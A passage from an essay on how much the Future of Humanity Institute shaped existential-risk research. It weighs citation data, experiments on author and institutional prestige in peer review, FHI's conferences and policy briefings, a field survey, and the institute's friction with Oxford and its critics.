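Jehn and colleagues searched a large database for every document that mentions "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cite the same works and discarded irrelevant groups, such as one about patients facing serious illness. This left ten groups, including AI, climate change, pandemics, food security and the foundations of the field. The number of documents published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the biggest topic, followed closely by climate change.

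The study gives no figure for FHI's share because its database usually records a researcher's university but not the institute within it. The most prolific authors were Baum and David Denkenberger, an engineer who works on feeding people after a disaster. Neither was on FHI's staff. The most prominent works were Bostrom's 2002 paper, the book he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of these. FHI was therefore one of several places that produced the research, but it produced most of the prominent works.

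Citations show that FHI was influential, but not what would have happened without it. Suppose a thousand authors cite Bostrom for a definition of existential risk. If Leslie had published a definition first, most of them would have cited Leslie instead, and their papers might have been nearly identical.

The search terms make this problem worse, because Bostrom introduced one of them and his book popularised the other. Counting books that contain the word "scientist" would similarly underestimate how much science people did before 1800, because nobody used the word until the 1830s. Nuclear war doesn't form a cluster in the results, although researchers have studied it for as long as climate change. In 2007, the climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon and their colleagues revived the study of nuclear winter using modern climate models, and they didn't need either of Bostrom's terms to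 do it. Without FHI, the same search might find almost nothing, while much of the research on climate, asteroids and nuclear winter carried on.

### A field with more climate and less cosmos

Without FHI, economists would still have had a theory of catastrophic risk by 2009, and risk analysts would have been pricing asteroid defences by 2007. A centre in Cambridge or the United States would probably have brought them together by about 2015, most likely under Rees or Baum. It would have studied climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and fitted more easily into existing departments. AI would have been a smaller part of the programme until around 2020, unless Tallinn or someone like him had funded work on it.

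Philosophers would have developed these ideas more slowly. Parfit's argument was already available, and somebody at Rutgers or Oxford would probably have returned to it between 2013 and 2020. If Bostrom had still written his two early papers, the resulting work might have looked much like Beckstead's dissertation. Without Bostrom, it would more likely have followed Sagan in counting only people on Earth, which would have weakened the argument very little.

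Leaving out lost potential would have mattered more. Climate scientists and economists ask how many people would die or how much poorer the survivors would be, and neither question covers permanent tyranny or the other bleak futures that Bostrom classed with extinction. A field without that idea would have had much less to offer when AI companies began building systems that could plausibly bring about such futures, though people who think climate change and nuclear war are the main dangers might still prefer it.

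## What an Oxford institute added: names, publishers, meetings and prestige

An Oxford affiliation may have helped FHI's ideas spread, but it wasn't enough on its own. Derek Parfit was a fellow of All Souls College, Oxford, when he argued in a 1984 book from Oxford University Press that extinction would be far worse than a war that killed 99% of people, yet hardly anyone acted on the argument for twenty years. FHI was at the same university and often had the same publisher, and within about ten years it was advising the United Nations.

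Names are the easiest part of the academic packaging to judge. Coining good ones takes a talent that Bostrom had and Oxford couldn't supply. According to Ough, Fin Moorhouse, who worked with Ord at FHI, pictures colleagues coining much of the field's terminology on a whiteboard. But Bostrom had named existential risk and astronomical waste before the institute existed, and a LessWrong user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" without any institution.

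### A Nobel laureate and a novice

In 1968 Robert Merton, the sociologist who thought that nearly all discoveries are multiples, argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for equally good work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who already have plenty receive more. Citation counts can't easily confirm the effect, because famous scientists' work may be better, so a proper test needs the same paper with different names on it.

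Huber, Inoua and colleagues ran such a test in *Nobel and novice* (2022), using a finance paper by two of them: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and reviewers then received a copy with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

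| Name on the paper | Reviewers who said "reject" | Reviewers who said "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Suppose an editor keeps a paper only if neither of two independent reviewers wants to reject it. On these figures, the editor would keep the paper 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's.

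Smith's name also helped to recruit reviewers. When the invitation mentioned Smith, 39% of those who replied agreed to review the paper, compared with 29% when it mentioned Inoua. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper were a bit kinder than average, which made up for some of the disadvantage.

Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University in California, so the experiment measures the effect of an author's name, not affiliation. In 2002, when Bostrom was a lecturer publishing in a transhumanist journal, his position was much closer to Inoua's. It was something like Smith's after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014.

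The Matthew effect also influences who gets credit afterwards. In a footnote, Ough quotes the opening of Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste, including the estimate that each century of delay loses at least 10⁴⁶ lives. Milan Ćirković made that estimate, but the passage attributes it only to "one recent paper", so Ough's readers see Bostrom's name and not Ćirković's. Fame is only part of the reason, since Bostrom also drew a better conclusion from the number than Ćirković did.

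### What an address does

The evidence about institutional affiliations is weaker. In a 1982 study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve papers to the journals that had published them, using invented authors at invented, unimpressive institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for supposedly serious flaws in their methods. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe this study in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, but also give a reason for caution. When an AI conference sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, the results suggested that only 38–64% of accepted papers would be accepted a second time. New reviewers might therefore have rejected many of the twelve papers even with the original names on them.

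Tomkins and colleagues' own experiment, at a 2017 conference on web search, had a comparison group. Every paper went to two reviewers who could see who had written it and two who couldn't. Knowing that a paper came from a top university multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.58, and knowing that it had a famous author multiplied them by 1.63. A paper with an even chance of pleasing a reviewer who couldn't see who wrote it would have about a 61% chance if the reviewer knew it came from a top university. For top companies the multiplier was 2.10, which suggests that computer scientists in 2017 were more impressed by companies like Google than by universities like Oxford.

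The reviewers had some choice over which papers they read, so the two groups weren't perfectly comparable. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design.

Two other experiments found less effect from a university's prestige. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned about 1,500 papers at the *American Economic Review* to anonymous or ordinary review, and authors at top universities did about equally well under both. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract that supposedly came from a more or less prestigious university. On a scale from 4 to 20, the average difference was almost certainly below 0.3 points. Political scientists were less willing to put the abstract on a conference programme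 when it was attributed to a high-status university.

But everyone in that experiment had agreed to read the abstract. Nielsen and colleagues point out that scientists may ignore papers from obscure places without reading them. This is a serious limitation for FHI, because its difficulty in 2005 was to get respectable people to read about human extinction at all.

Prestige can also spread ideas through hiring. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) examined how five research topics, such as quantum computing, were taken up by 205 North American computer science departments. Half of the 5,032 computer scientists in the study had trained at 18 of those departments. In 37% of cases, a department took up a topic by hiring someone who already worked on it, usually from a more prestigious university.

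Morgan and colleagues then simulated how an idea would spread if it could pass only along these hiring links. They represented an idea's quality by the chance that it passes from one department to the next, so "quality" here means how easily people pass ideas on rather than whether they are right. Prestige helped low-quality ideas most, while high-quality ones usually spread widely wherever they started. The idea of existential risk is easy to pass on, so if the model applies to philosophy at all, it depended on Oxford less than the 33 types of information hazard did.

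FHI's staff carried its ideas elsewhere, mostly outside philosophy departments. Ough counts dozens of former staff at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. For example, Jan Leike spent time at FHI before helping to develop a widely used method of training language models on human feedback. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic. Oxford's reputation may have helped FHI to recruit such people, but the AI companies presumably hired them for their work on AI.

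### Philosophers and civil servants

All of these experiments took place outside philosophy, but De Cruz argues in *Prestige Bias* that prestige also distorts philosophers' judgements of quality. The blog Leiter Reports (2016) had suggested, in response to an earlier presentation of hers, that "excellence" might be a better word for what she was calling prestige. Morgan and colleagues admit that the same doubt applies to their simulation, because better ideas might come from better universities.

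The effect may be larger in philosophy because a paper that introduces a concept has no data to check, so a reviewer may rely more on the author's reputation. But Tomkins and colleagues cite research showing that anonymous review is more common in the soft sciences than in the natural sciences. If philosophy is similar, Oxford's name would have helped Bostrom less with referees than with people deciding what to read.

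The evidence about government officials is more direct. Carey Doberstein, a Canadian political scientist, asked civil servants in British Columbia to judge the credibility of excerpts from policy research. For half of them, he switched the names of the organisations credited with the research. When an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, appeared to come from the University of Toronto, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300%, as Doberstein reports in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* When a University of Toronto article appeared to come from a left-wing think tank, the odds fell by 68%. If a reader started with an even chance of giving the higher rating, that chance would rise to about 80% in the first case and fall to 24% in the second.

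Doberstein found similar results in three other provinces, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). He worries that officials are "giving academics a free pass".

This experiment compares universities with think tanks whose politics were well known, not Oxford with a less famous university. It suggests that Bostrom could have worked at any decent university and kept much of his credibility with officials, but could have lost a lot of it at a private institute. Research-based advocacy groups were rated even less credible than think tanks, and a civil servant could easily have mistaken MIRI for an advocacy group.

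### Three papers, three addresses

Bostrom's own papers give another way to separate the journal from the address, since he published three of the five ideas from different places.

| Paper | Address | Journal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, 2002 | Yale | An online transhumanist journal | Became the field's founding paper |
| Astronomical waste, 2003 | Oxford's philosophy faculty | *Utilitas*, an established journal | Became a standard argument among effective altruists |
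| Information hazards, 2011 | Oxford, as FHI's director | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, a minor journal | Caught on quickly on the forums, slowly in biology |

The choice of journal seems to have mattered very little. The paper in the least prestigious venue became the best known of the three, and the one in *Utilitas* had no obvious advantage over the others. Most readers probably never saw the journals, because Bostrom posted his papers on his website.

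FHI's name did not give the term "information hazards" a clear advantage either, since biologists took little notice of it until the institute employed people who knew biology.

We can't conclude from three papers by one person that only the author mattered, because we don't know how they would have done under someone else's name. The field also grew quickly after 2010, so most of the people who cited the 2002 paper did so when its author was already famous and the copy on his website said "Oxford University". That affiliation, which the paper didn't originally have, may explain part of its success.

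The little evidence from before 2005 avoids this problem. Yudkowsky was using the term "existential risk" on the Extropians list within three months, so transhumanists clearly didn't need Oxford's endorsement to take up the idea. But people on the list already knew Bostrom, so this is little evidence of how the paper would have reached anyone else.

### A conference, a book and a dinner

In 2008 FHI held a conference and workshops on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with chapters on subjects including asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Sandberg calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community. People who study asteroids and people who study nuclear weapons normally have little reason to meet each other or Yudkowsky, who spoke there about AI.

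The book put Yudkowsky's work beside chapters by established scientists and into university libraries, which a website couldn't do. That is probably the clearest benefit of the publisher. But FHI's Oxford base wasn't strictly necessary for it. Ćirković, the book's other editor, worked in Belgrade, and John Leslie, at a Canadian university, had found an academic publisher for a book on human extinction twelve years earlier. FHI's contribution was staff with time to organise a conference and edit a book.

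FHI also tried to reach people outside universities. Peter Taylor, an FHI research associate, started a network to bring scientific expertise on risk to insurers. Later meetings concentrated on AI. At FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was a few months old, gave a talk. In 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy of AI, where Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave the main address.

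So FHI was bringing AI researchers together with people worried about AI three years before the book came out. But MIRI had been running its own conference, the Singularity Summit, since 2006. FHI took part in the meetings that Sandberg calls influential, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit outside any university, organized them. Oxford may have made it easier to attract academics around 2008, when the subject was obscure, but this advantage had largely gone by 2015.

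The most valuable meeting may have been a dinner with James Martin. According to FHI folklore, Oxford liked to seat rich donors beside interesting academics, and this is how Bostrom got Martin's attention. Ough admits that Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which, so the story may have been embellished. Still, Martin wanted to give money to Oxford, and it's hard to see how Bostrom would have received any of it elsewhere.

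### From Oxford to the United Nations

Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies in October 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* came out. After publishing *The Precipice* in March 2020, Ord wrote a short piece on existential risks for that year's UN *Human Development Report*, and Boris Johnson quoted him to the General Assembly in September 2021.

Johnson's speech illustrates what Oxford's name could do. He introduced Ord as "the Oxford philosopher" and didn't mention FHI. The publisher can't have been responsible, because *The Precipice* came from Bloomsbury, a commercial house. Given Doberstein's results, a speechwriter would probably have been less willing to quote a philosopher from a private institute in California. But Johnson had also studied at Oxford, and he may simply have liked the line.

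The speech is a much poorer example of influence on policy, because Johnson borrowed Ord's comparison between humanity and a reckless teenager but didn't adopt his priorities. Johnson used the comparison to argue for action on climate change ahead of a summit in Glasgow. Ord takes climate change seriously, but in *The Precipice* he puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of his figure for AI.

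The British parliament also invited several FHI staff to present their work. By then the institute employed specialists in biosecurity and AI policy, so it isn't obvious whether parliament invited them for their Oxford affiliation or their expertise.

### What people in the field remembered

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, which funded FHI, surveyed people doing or considering work on the long-term future. It asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose gives the main results, from up to 217 people, in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

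| Item | Position in the survey's summary |
|---|---|
| FHI | Among the seven most influential |
| Bostrom's works | Among the seven most influential |
| Yudkowsky's works | Among the seven most influential |
| LessWrong | Second tier |
| MIRI | In neither group |

The rest of the top group consisted of Peter Singer's works, two effective altruist organisations, and local and university groups. According to another EA Forum post, no single item received more than 10% of the points Open Philanthropy awarded for influence. FHI and Bostrom's writing together therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the points, even among people unusually likely to have come across them.

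MIRI's absence from both groups is a bit misleading. People who had read Yudkowsky's essays would have credited those rather than MIRI, where he worked. MIRI also ran some of its workshops with the Center for Applied Rationality, which is in the second tier, and the survey sometimes split the credit between them. Credit for FHI and Bostrom can instead overlap, because someone who joined FHI after reading *Superintelligence* could credit both.

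Respondents reacted badly more often to organisations and writing associated with the rationalists. This is some evidence that FHI's academic style appealed to people the forums would have put off, although the summary doesn't include how often people reacted badly to FHI.

Oxford also had an influence that had little to do with research. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the influence that people attributed to effective altruist groups. Famous universities evidently produced many recruits, but this could be because of the students they admit, or because their student groups were older.

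The survey has obvious weaknesses. Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, knew who gave which answers, and mostly heard from people whose careers had gone the way it hoped. It says leaders of FHI and MIRI also advised on the survey's design. Most of the influence the survey recorded probably dates from 2015 to 2018, when FHI was large and Bostrom was famous. Someone who discovered existential risk through FHI in 2016 might otherwise have discovered it through LessWrong in 2017. Open Philanthropy asked people whether something else would have had a similar effect, but the published scores don't take their answers into account.

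### Paperwork

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and five books. That is a lot for a director and three researchers, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of it may have been written to satisfy grants. The institute didn't have enough unrestricted money, so it applied for ordinary academic funding and then had to do the research it had promised. It did some work on insurance because an insurance company provided part of its funding. Professors from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so FHI had to hire people whose work they could understand.

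Without Oxford, Bostrom might have avoided these demands, but only if he had found a donor who asked for nothing in return. Yudkowsky had more freedom at MIRI but much less money in the early years.

The drawbacks of being part of Oxford changed once FHI had large private grants. Administrators invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. The hiring freeze began in late 2020, and by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

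Being part of Oxford also had practical disadvantages. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but the university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The larger project never happened. An independent nonprofit could have hired the engineers within days.

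FHI was partly to blame for its troubles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI manager who later ran the Cambridge centre, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail when they should have used Outlook. The faculty once had to keep paying for a visitor's SIM card because FHI had forgotten to cancel it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

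FHI and the philosophy faculty disagreed about research as well as SIM cards. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A more polite director might have kept the institute open for longer, but he would still have had to justify to the faculty why he employed so many people who weren't philosophers.

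Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. At the time, the staff considered moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. They knew how much paperwork staying at Oxford involved, so their reluctance is fairly good evidence that the name was worth something to them, though they may simply have been attached to a famous place.

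### Borrowed authority

Critics of FHI see its prestige as a problem. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that a good part of its research was low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. If she is right, Oxford's name made matters worse, because officials who defer to academics would have accepted weak arguments they might have questioned from a think tank.

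Other critics object to FHI's outlook more than to its standards. Émile Torres argues that longtermism has roots in eugenics, and found apparent evidence in an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996. In it he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would interpret the claim. Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, called it disgusting and apologised, though some of his colleagues found the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it didn't consider him a racist. The email damaged FHI's reputation, but it doesn't determine whether the argument about astronomical waste is sound.

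Oxford's philosophers may not have meant to lend FHI the university's authority. An academic from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard" for FHI. To Johnson's audience, "the Oxford philosopher" must have sounded like an endorsement by the university, but it meant only that Ord worked there.

The best reply is that FHI did the research. Seth Baum, who ran a rival institute and thinks Bostrom's picture of a single all-powerful AI is out of date, compares FHI favourably with celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker, who have pronounced on humanity's future without studying it in similar depth. FHI usually answered Cremer's point about underlying causes by saying that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to produce quick results, especially from a small institute. That is a reasonable excuse for a group of four people but a less convincing one for a group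 of forty with £13 million.

People who disagreed with Bostrom, such as David Thorstad, could also use Oxford's name. Cremer's criticisms probably get more attention because she used to work at FHI.
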